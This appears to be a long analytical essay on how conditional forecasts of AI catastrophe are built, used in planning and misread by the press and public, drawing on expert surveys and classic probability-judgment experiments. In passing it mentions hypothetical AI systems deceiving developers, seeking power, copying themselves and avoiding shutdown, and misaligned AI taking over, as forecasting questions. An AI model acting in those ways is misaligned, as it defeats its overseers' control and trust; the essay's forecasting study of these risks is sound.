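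| | Slow (2% risk) | Moderate (5%) | Rapid (10%) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts, early 2026 | 26% | 53% | 21% | 5.3% |
| After news of faster progress | 10% | 50% | 40% | 6.7% |

The overall risk rises by 1.4 percentage points, and nobody has to repeat the risk survey. The 5% is a guess, but any figure from 3% to 8% gives a rise of 1.3 to 1.5 points.

In May 2026 METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI can complete alone, tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that LEAP's experts had expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, more than seven months later.

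The shortcut works only if the news has no bearing on the danger once we know which scenario we are in. With C for catastrophe, s for the scenario and N for the news:

P(C | s, N) = P(C | s)

A fall in the price of chips probably meets this requirement, but evidence that a model has deceived its developers doesn't, because it makes every scenario look more dangerous.

News about governments can also change the conditional risks. On June 12, 2026, two days after LEAP's risk survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some panelists had expected frightening events to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who took the order as a sign that governments will act quickly might lower their estimate of the risk under rapid progress from 10% to 7%. With the second row's weights,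 the overall risk would then be 5.5%, close to its original value.

A single event can push the two parts of the calculation in opposite directions. GPT-4's release in March 2023 led many people to expect AGI sooner, which alone would have raised their risk estimates. But in the institute's 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, six of the "concerned" participants lowered their risk estimates, and three of them cited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release.

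### Choosing between plans

A plan's value is the risk it would remove if AGI arrived on a given date, multiplied by the probability of that date and added up over all the dates. With R(t) for the risk removed if AGI arrives at t:

value of plan = Σ P(t) × R(t)

Suppose a quick measure, such as tighter security at AI companies, would reduce risk by 3 percentage points, but only if AGI came early. Suppose also that a slow program, such as training a new generation of safety researchers, would reduce risk by 2 points, but only if AGI came late.

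| Chance of early AGI | Value of the quick measure | Value of the slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 40% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 60% | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |

The quick measure is better once early AGI is more than 40% likely. If it also reduced risk by 1 point when AGI came late, it would be better from 25% upward. A planner can therefore often choose without a precise forecast of when AGI will arrive. For example, two people who put the probability of early AGI at 50% and 90% should both choose the quick measure.

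The formula uses the amount of risk that a plan removes, not the total risk. If early AGI carried a 60% risk that nobody could reduce and late AGI carried a 20% risk that good work could halve, only work aimed at late AGI would reduce risk. A high conditional risk is a reason to look hard for ways to reduce it, but it doesn't show that any exist.

R(t) also has to be causal, in the sense of the previous section, and the formula assumes that the plan does not change when AGI arrives. To evaluate a plan to delay AGI, a planner would have to calculate the overall risk twice, once with the delay and once without.

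The choice is usually less all-or-nothing than the 40% threshold implies, because the first money spent on a plan tends to do the most good. Suppose the first half of a budget would remove 2 points of risk if spent on the quick measure, and the second half only 1 more. For the slow program, the figures are 1.5 and 0.5. Splitting the budget is then best when the chance of early AGI is between 20% and 60%.

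Few surveys include a question about how much risk a plan would remove. Saeri and colleagues asked experts this in their Delphi study, but not separately for fast and slow AI progress, so a planner can't use the answers to compare a quick measure with a slow one.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much their value depends on when AGI arrives. Some are worth having on any timeline, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only on some timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see how jobs are affected makes sense if it isn't. In the formula, a policy of the first kind has a similar R(t) for every date, so its value barely changes when forecasts do.

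### Policies and plans that assume fast progress

Karger and colleagues asked economists how six policies would affect US growth and employment by 2030, both overall and under rapid AI progress. They told the economists to ignore the circumstances in which a policy might pass. That instruction avoids the problem FutureSearch had with its forecast of a pause on AI training.

One policy would give workers in industries at high risk of automation up to $25,000 a year for retraining if they lose their jobs. The median economist expected it to raise the share of adults in the labor force by 0.5 percentage points overall, and by 1 point under rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues estimate that the 1-point increase equals about 2.76 million people.

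Retraining seems to work twice as well under rapid progress, but that isn't where most of its expected benefit comes from. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, so it contributes about 0.14 of the 0.5 points. Futures with slower progress contribute the remaining 72%. (This is approximate, because the effects are medians and the 14% is an average.)

A "Manhattan Project for AI" would spend 0.4% of US output a year on speeding up AI. The median economist expected it to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth overall but 0.2 under rapid progress, perhaps because there would be less left to speed up. The median economist expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to leave growth unchanged and lower labor force participation by 2 percentage points, both overall and under rapid progress.

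Karger and colleagues also asked which policies people supported, but didn't specify a scenario. Among economists, 72% supported retraining and 37% supported a basic income. The answers don't show what they would want if progress were rapid, which a government preparing for that possibility would need to know. Several doubted that retraining could keep up with automation under rapid progress.

Timelines also seem to influence how AI safety workers want to spend money. At the February 2026 summit discussed earlier, the organizers asked attendees whether the field should spend more or less on each kind of risk, on a scale from −2 (less) to +2 (more). The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, or slightly less spending than now. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward spending less.

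One possible reason, based on the planning rule, is that money has to go to misalignment now to do any good if AGI is close, whereas other funders have time to step in if it is distant. But attendees who expected AGI early also tended to see more risk overall, which could produce the same split. Some respondents may also have read the question as being about a growing budget, and others a fixed one. The organizers didn't ask how much the spending would reduce risk for each arrival date, so we can't distinguish between these explanations using the answers.

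Others have published whole plans that assume an early date. Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025) imagines an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and refuses to delay it by more than three months. It defines AGI as AI that can replace a top researcher at such a company. The plan also assumes no major breakthroughs in safety research and no major treaties. Hobbhahn considered this timeline likely, but argued that people who expected AGI later should still give it more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan.

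Planners can overlook what else a condition implies. Hobbhahn assumes a company unwilling to wait more than three months and asks it to accept higher costs to keep its models' reasoning readable, but admits that such a company might refuse those costs too.

Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow AI down. Jurkovic argues that in many futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment, only a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months would prevent catastrophe. Jurkovic therefore recommends that non-technical safety workers press for one at AI companies or in California, or in Washington if a severe enough incident happens first.

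A median of early 2028 still puts half the probability on later dates, when slower work could produce results. The planning rule supports Jurkovic's advice if a quick campaign would remove much more risk than slower work, or if too many people are already doing the slower work. Jurkovic does think most non-technical safety workers are pursuing strategies that won't produce results in time.

### Finding warning signs

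A planner who prepares for several futures needs to know which events to watch for. Conditional questions can help identify them, because a good warning sign is an event that is reasonably likely and would change the risk estimate a lot.

Take a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and is considering two possible signs.

| | Chance that it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Average change in the estimate |
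|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign A | 1% | 50% | 9.6% | 0.8 points |
| Sign B | 30% | 20% | 5.7% | 6 points |

Sign A would be far more alarming than Sign B, but it will almost certainly not happen, and its absence would barely change the estimate. Sign B is informative whether or not it appears. If it doesn't appear, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 5.7%, which people who watch only for bad news may forget to do.

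An oracle who revealed whether AI will cause extinction would change this forecaster's estimate by 18 points on average (a 10% chance of a 90-point rise and a 90% chance of a 10-point fall). Sign B is therefore a third as informative as the oracle. McCaslin and colleagues use this kind of scale, called the percentage of maximum value of information, to search for good questions about AI risk.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some of these chances were conditional on an earlier event, hence the method's name, "conditional trees". The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what their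 estimate of the extinction risk would be if it did or didn't happen.

The team compared 13 of these questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

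| Question | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems take away many people's assets, votes or freedom of movement, by 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.7% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that is seeking power, by 2050 | 1.6% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.4% |
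| Best of the popular platform questions | 0.3% |

Even the best question is worth only about 6% as much as knowing the outcome. The sample is also tiny, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that the superforecasters were giving very low probabilities for distant events, sometimes very quickly. The superforecasters, all fairly skeptical about AI risk, preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts, all highly concerned, put more value on questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI. Which warning signs belong on a list therefore depends on whose views the list is meant to change.

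An event with a high score may still come too late to be a good early warning. Many plans will be too late by the time AI has killed people on a large scale and governments have failed to respond. The score measures only how much an event would change a belief, so a planner also needs to know whether it would change a decision.

At a 50% chance of early AGI, the planner chooses the quick measure, worth 1.5 points of risk reduction, over the slow program. If a test result will move that chance to either 45% or 55%, the quick measure is still better in both cases, so the result has no value for this decision. If a result will instead move the chance to 20% or 80%, with equal probability, the planner can wait and then choose the slow program at 20% (worth 1.6 points) or the quick measure at 80% (worth 2.4 points). The average is 2 points, half a point more than choosing now, so the result is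 worth waiting for if the delay adds less than half a point of risk.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2023 study in which 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks looking for questions that might settle their disagreement. They wanted ones, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their views about existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

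One of the questions whose answer would most change the risk estimates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would raise their estimates, while the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities had little effect on either group's estimates, although they are among the easiest things to monitor.

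Even so, the institute expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. This is partly because a consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. The median skeptic, whose estimate is 0.12%, can therefore see at most a 1.2% chance of their estimate ever reaching 10%. A question can greatly raise such a person's estimate only if they think the alarming answer is very unlikely.

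Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments name in advance the signs that would be reasons to revise their plans. For example, AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself would be a reason to revise plans that assume a late AGI. But they advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. People dispute what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Governments can still require officials to review a plan by a certain date after a sign appears, without fixing the decision in advance.

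### Planning for the 10% date or the median

Some planners want a single deadline. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 forum post, argues that it should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median year. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the post says humanity would already be preparing if aliens had a 10% chance of landing within 10 to 15 years. An updated version, *AI Risk timelines* (2026), puts the 10% date in 2026 and calls for an immediate global pause.

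AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the choice of which date to plan around can matter a great deal.

The 2022 post also proposes a survey that would ask by what year AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and how likely a catastrophe is if it arrives in that year. Ordinary risk estimates also average over later dates, so they probably understate the danger of an early arrival. A few months later, respondents in Lifland's thread came close to answering the second question. Their median risk was 72% for arrival in the late 2020s, but they were a small and unusually worried group.

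The better deadline for safety work depends on how much rushing weakens the work, not only on how high the stakes are. Suppose a thorough program would be ready by the median forecast date for AGI and would reduce risk by 5 percentage points if AGI hadn't arrived by then. It has a 50% chance of being ready in time, so its expected reduction is 2.5 points. A rushed version, ready by the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, has a 90% chance of being in time. It is better if it would reduce risk by at least 2.8 points, a little over half as much as the thorough version. If it would reduce risk by only 2 points, its expected reduction is 1.8 points and the later deadline is better.

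Multiplying all these risks by ten would not change which program is better. High stakes are a reason to spend more on both programs, but the deadline depends on how much hurrying reduces quality.

Some of the forecasts behind the 2026 post's 10% figure are about whether a single AI system can pass a set of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. One commenter argued that an AI could pass those tests without being dangerous. The post's author replied that a system general enough to pass them all could also do AI research and improve itself. If the commenter is right, the date by which dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving is later than the one the post used to set its deadline.

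Sarma and colleagues present arguments for and against preparing early for AGI. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, whereas staff hired and testing facilities built too early would still be useful. But hasty regulation can favor large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody would know what research had been lost. They also warn that the argument from high stakes can be used to justify almost any amount of precaution.

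One proposal is to use different dates for different policies. Security planning should use the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous ability does much more harm than building a testing program too soon. Help for displaced workers can start once job losses are visible, although governments need to set up the programs beforehand. This seems more sensible than a universal 10% rule, since the harm from acting too early or too late varies so much between policies.

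### Forgetting how likely the condition is

A detailed scenario is easier to plan for than a spread of dates, but planners may start to assume it will happen. In the earlier example, someone who plans as if early AGI were certain will choose the quick measure. If the real chance of early AGI is 20%, that choice reduces risk by 0.6 points, while the slow program would have reduced it by 1.6.

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario in the field, shows how easily a date can be repeated without its probability. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* treated the new dates from Kokotajlo and colleagues as a postponement. But it also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

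Three months later the dates moved the other way, when the AI Futures Project changed Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An organization that had planned around any one of these dates would have had to rewrite its plans after each change. Assigning a probability to each date would have let it adjust the probabilities instead.

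Policy advice can include a forecast without a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes recommendations that Anthropic sent to the US government in March 2025. The company wrote that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. The Redwood post is skeptical of the date. In the quoted passage, the company also doesn't say how confident it was, so officials can't use the passage to decide how much to spend on being ready by then.

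Supporters of scenario planning reply that a plan needs details and that planners who wait for agreed probabilities would never start. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. After a 2025 exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urged governments to address the most challenging AI scenarios immediately. CIGI's reasons were that these scenarios are becoming more plausible, that time may be short, and that the risks are large.

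This reply is a convincing argument for writing plans but a much less convincing one for carrying them out. Hobbhahn described the 2025 plan as a "low-effort post", and a 10% chance of AGI by 2027 is reason enough to write something that takes so little effort. A company that followed the plan would have to pay for tighter security and constant monitoring of its models, and perhaps accept a three-month delay. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the chance of AGI by 2027 is 10% or 50%.

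## How readers misunderstand conditional risk figures

Readers of forecasts, like planners, forget how likely a condition is. They also make several related mistakes that psychologists have studied since the 1970s. The experiments used medical tests, personality sketches and weather reports, but similar errors about AI forecasts have appeared in a newsletter, press coverage and forecasters' own reports.

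### Swapping the event and the condition

The standard demonstration is to ask how likely a 40-year-old woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive at a routine screening. In the question, 1% of the women screened have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The right answer is 7.8%. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites an earlier study in which 95 out of 100 physicians answered between 70% and 80%. That study was informal, but Gigerenzer reports that German doctors in a later experiment most often answered 90%, when the true figure was about 10%.

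The physicians had apparently mixed up the probability of a positive test given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive test. The first is high, but the second is low because most women don't have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So only 8 of the 103 women with positive tests have cancer.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage measured how much counts help by giving 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems of this kind, each in one version with percentages and one with counts, and asking them to write down their reasoning. The students solved 16% of the problems correctly with percentages and 46% with counts. Their most common mistake, in 14% of all answers, was to give the probability that *both* events happen. In about 9% of answers, they gave the reversed probability or a number close to it.

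Readers can make the same mistakes with AI forecasts. The invented forecaster who pictured 100 futures put the risk of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 at 20%, but the chance of AGI by 2070 given a catastrophe at 80%. Someone who hears that 80% of the catastrophes occur in futures with AGI by 2070 could easily conclude that AGI by 2070 carries an 80% risk of catastrophe.

When asked for a conditional probability, the students most often erred by giving a joint one. Readers of AI forecasts are likely to make a slightly different error, which is to see "20% given AGI" and remember "20%", turning a conditional probability into an overall one. The experiment shows that people have trouble telling these probabilities apart, but it doesn't show how often readers drop a condition.

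### Judging a detailed story likelier than part of it

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people readily break this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman who was deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students at the University of British Columbia whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it.

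Professional forecasters made the same kind of error about world events. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 participants, mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

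Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A breakdown in relations seems quite likely given an invasion, and that high conditional estimate raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen.

In one study, 147 students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, although it is part of the first. Their estimates for the second group averaged 45%. Other students were asked the conditional question, what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their estimates averaged 59%. The students who made the error therefore hadn't simply answered the conditional question by mistake, but confusion with it probably raised their estimates.

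A scenario in which a race between the United States and China leads to an AI takeover by 2035 can't be more probable than an AI takeover by 2035 from any cause. Readers may still think it more probable because it supplies a cause. This bias is the opposite of the one Soares described in Carlsmith's argument, where multiplying many hesitant estimates makes a risk look too small.

### A percentage of what?

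Even a forecast with no stated condition can leave readers unsure what the percentage refers to. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports an autumn 2002 survey that asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the forecast in the title means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on three out of ten days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in the other cities did. The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

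When people explained a "30% chance of rain" in their own words, several in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Readers could similarly take a "10% chance of an AI catastrophe" to mean that 10% of experts expect one. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a global catastrophe could also confuse them, because the 10% risk under rapid AI progress is the chance that more than 10% of humanity dies.

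Misunderstanding the forecast made little difference to what people did. Those who chose the correct meaning would take an umbrella on a one-hour errand once the chance of rain reached about 56%, compared with 54% for those who thought the number meant the share of the time it would rain and 51% for those who thought it meant the share of the region that would get rain. But people can learn how to respond to rain forecasts without knowing what the number means because the forecasts come every day, and they don't get that practice with forecasts for 2100.

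### How the answer format changes small probabilities

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who came largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, a co-author of one of the tournament write-ups. Their median unconditional probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%.

The institute later asked people from the same sample again, in a different format. Respondents first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than before, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

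The institute changed two things at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the "1 in X" format and how much from the examples of rare events. Either could have acted as an anchor, a number that people start from and adjust too little. One proposed follow-up would separate the two effects by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as "1 in X". The percentage format may also act as an anchor by drawing people toward whole numbers between 1 and 99.

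An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's forecasters because most of its experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the public's shift was so large that experts could be far less susceptible and still change their answers a thousandfold. A shift that large seems unlikely for experts who worked out an estimate step by step, but it is a real concern for those who answered 1% in a quick survey because it was the smallest number that came to mind.

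Small conditional forecasts can depend on the format in which experts answer. The LEAP experts gave a 10% risk by 2100 under rapid progress, and people often use percentages of that size. They gave a 0.08% risk by 2030 under slow progress, but people don't often use percentages that small, and a different format might have produced a very different number. Comparisons between a moderate risk and a tiny one are therefore especially unreliable.

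Published figures for the public vary widely even when the format stays the same. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites its own earlier research, in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A headline saying that the public sees a 15% risk would describe those answers poorly.

### Comparing figures with different conditions

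Some documented misreadings of AI forecasts come from the conditions attached to them. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI is developed by 2070. It also gave an overall chance of 25% that misaligned AI would take over and cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A newsletter divided the overall figure by the conditional one (25% / 38% = 66%) and inferred that takeover accounts for about two thirds of the total risk from AI.

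The 25% is unconditional, while the 38% covers only futures with AGI by 2070. A reader pointed this out and redid the sum using the group's 81% chance of transformative AI. If AI can take over only in futures with transformative AI, then:

P(takeover | transformative AI) = 25% / 81% ≈ 31%

Dividing 31% by 38% gives about four fifths instead of two thirds. The newsletter's writer accepted the correction.

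The new figure is better, but its two parts still have different conditions and deadlines. The 31% assumes transformative AI and covers takeover by 2100, whereas the 38% assumes AGI by 2070 and has no stated deadline. These differences could change the result. Suppose the group gave AGI by 2070 a 70% chance. If all 25 points of takeover risk came from futures with AGI by 2070, the risk of takeover given AGI by 2070 would be 36%, or 94% of the 38%. If only 22 of the points did, it would be 31%, or 83%. For a proper comparison, the group would have to estimate both risks under the same condition and with the same deadline.

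Another survey asked researchers to *assume* that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. Someone in an online discussion linked to this survey as evidence of researchers' consensus on the total risk from AGI. Another participant objected that it contained no such estimate, and the first person said they had linked to the wrong survey.

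That may have been a slip rather than a misreading, but anyone who followed the link and quoted the 50% as the risk from AI would have made the physicians' mistake. The figure is the chance of a takeover given a catastrophe. A researcher who puts the total risk at 10%, and agrees that half of it comes from takeover, gives takeover scenarios a 5% chance.

### The 23% that wasn't a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported a forecast in the first published results from LEAP. It had asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI at the end of 2030, and the average expert's forecast was 23%. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely match that scenario.

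Readers can mistake an expected share of votes for a probability. A candidate who is expected to win 55% of the vote, for example, may have a 90% chance of winning. Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, raised the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal analyzed it in detail. In titotal's example, an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance but doesn't fully trust the panel to recognize it could give three different answers, depending on the question.

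| What the question asks for | The expert's answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 23% |
| Chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| Expected share of panelists who choose "rapid" | About 37% |

The second answer assumes the panel picks "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, which gives (23% × 90%) + (77% × 20%) = 36%. For the third answer, the expert expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 of 57 if it isn't. The weighted average is 21 votes, or 37%. (titotal's post gives 20 votes, or 35%.) An average is the right answer because the institute scores these forecasts by squared error.

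Working backward from the published 23% shows how little it reveals about the experts' own views. Write p for the expert's probability of rapid progress, h for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and f for the share that would choose it anyway:

expected share = p × h + (1 − p) × f

If h is 95% and f is 5%, an answer of 23% means the expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. On titotal's less reliable panel, 13 of the 57 votes are mistaken, which is already 23%, so the same answer would mean the expert thinks rapid progress is almost impossible. The share equals the probability if the expert expects the whole panel to vote correctly.

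The panelists may not have answered the question as written, either. It came with more than three pages of scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure what the results mean. The 23% is probably an average of probabilities from some panelists and predicted vote shares from others.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking for forecasts of the panel's verdict because these, unlike forecasts of "rapid progress" itself, can be scored even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, the research director, also argued that the method separates a panelist's personal stubbornness from what the group will think. If Bob would call progress rapid whatever happened, his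 prediction of other experts' votes is more useful than his own vote.

titotal accepted that scoring is worthwhile but replied that a single answer can't separate Bob's view of AI from Bob's view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think the panel will vote at random. titotal's remedy is to ask first for the expert's own probability, and then for predictions about the panel that can be scored. This would serve both purposes, at the cost of a longer survey.

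Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that this was one of 18 questions, but pointed out that few of the others were about AI progress in general. Karger's point holds up fairly well for estimates of overall risk. If the true probability of rapid progress were 15% instead of 23%, and the other eight percentage points belonged to moderate progress with an assumed risk of 5%, the overall risk by 2100 would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. The difference between 15% and 23% matters much more to someone who wants to know whether experts expect rapid progress.

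The institute's later survey on the US economy did ask for a probability, but it asked about the panel's most common choice, so titotal's expert would still answer 36%, not 23%.

### Press reports of the AI Impacts surveys

Most people encounter these forecasts through headlines. After AI Impacts published its survey of 2,778 researchers in January 2024, headlines claimed in various wordings that researchers think AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

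The claim that researchers think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction leaves out several details. The question about AI advances covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, so a respondent could have answered 5% while expecting people to survive. "Researchers think" also suggests a shared view, but 5% is only the median of widely differing answers.

A hurried reader could take the median estimate of 5% to mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction, just as some people thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three in ten meteorologists expected it. Between 38% and 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or higher, and it would be a worse error to conclude that they expect a catastrophe. Scientific American avoids both errors by reporting that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

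The headlines may also have left out an assumption, depending on which question they were about. The median was 5% both for the question that assumed HLMI and for the general question that didn't, so the number alone doesn't show which question a journalist meant.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey partly because of the HLMI assumption. He told Scientific American that not every researcher takes HLMI for granted, and that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He is right that researchers don't all take HLMI for granted, which is a good reason not to report the answers as overall risks. But his claim about alarming conclusions goes too far. Respondents also had to divide their probability among good, neutral and bad outcomes, and the result would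 have been reassuring if they had put nearly all of it on the good ones. The objection also doesn't apply to the questions that didn't assume HLMI, where the medians were just as high or higher.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven complained that the survey gave no mechanism for extinction and didn't make clear what the AI could do or when. This was in effect a request for more assumptions, whereas Dietterich wanted fewer. The institute's scenarios partly meet the request, but each added detail narrows the set of futures that an answer covers, which makes the answer easier to misreport.

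Other critics questioned whether the respondents were representative. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and roughly one in seven answered. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to respond, and noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Some critics also suspected that AI Impacts' funding from supporters of effective altruism had influenced its questions. Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered that AI researchers' views on existential risk are important enough to justify at least one survey. Better reporting wouldn't fix an unrepresentative sample, but the critics didn't estimate how much the sample had changed the results.

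### What different readers need

Conditional figures are most useful to forecasters, who want to find out where they disagree. They need the exact wording of the question and each person's own set of answers, because medians from separate questions can't be combined exactly. Policymakers also need several conditional risks, along with the probability of each condition and ideally an estimate of how much a policy would change the risk under each condition.

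Journalists have room for one sentence, which other people will then shorten. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists in Italy reduce a percentage to "it will rain or it will not rain". A sentence about AI should therefore still be true when quoted alone.

Members of the public who aren't choosing between plans will usually find an overall risk more helpful than the risk under one scenario. But the overall figure doesn't show what it depends on, so they also need some sense of which scenarios are dangerous. The table shows how the LEAP panel's forecast of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 could be written for each group.

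| Reader | Version of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | Median risk of 10% given the rapid scenario and 2% given the slow one, with every panelist's own answers |
| Policymaker | Slow progress: 24% likely, 2% risk. Rapid progress: 20% likely, 10% risk. Moderate progress: 50% likely, risk not published |
| Journalist | If AI progress is rapid until 2030, which experts give about a one-in-five chance, they see a 10% risk that AI will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 |
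| Public | Picture 1,000 possible futures. AI causes a global catastrophe in roughly 40 to 80 of them. Progress is rapid in about 200, and about 20 of those end in catastrophe |

The range of 40 to 80 comes from the earlier calculation that assumed a risk of 2% to 10% under moderate progress. Without the 40 to 80 range, a reader could mistake the 20 catastrophes under rapid progress for the total.

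### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to state the condition in the headline. The institute's heading about "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" could have been "If AGI arrives this century, experts' median date is 2050". "If" is better than "when" because "when" presents the assumption as a prediction.

Clear wording is necessary but probably not enough. Tversky and Kahneman's heart-attack question was unambiguous, and most students still got it wrong. Italian websites explained that a 70% chance of rain doesn't mean it will rain for 70% of the time, yet people in Milan favored that interpretation. Describing a condition vividly without giving its probability may even increase misunderstanding, because readers tend to find an outcome more believable once they have a cause for it.

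The condition's probability should therefore go beside the risk. The improved heading would become "Experts see an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a median date of 2050". Some experimental evidence supports this. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before estimating the percentage who were over 55 and had had a heart attack, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. But the students had to think of the number themselves, and readers may skip over one that somebody else supplies.

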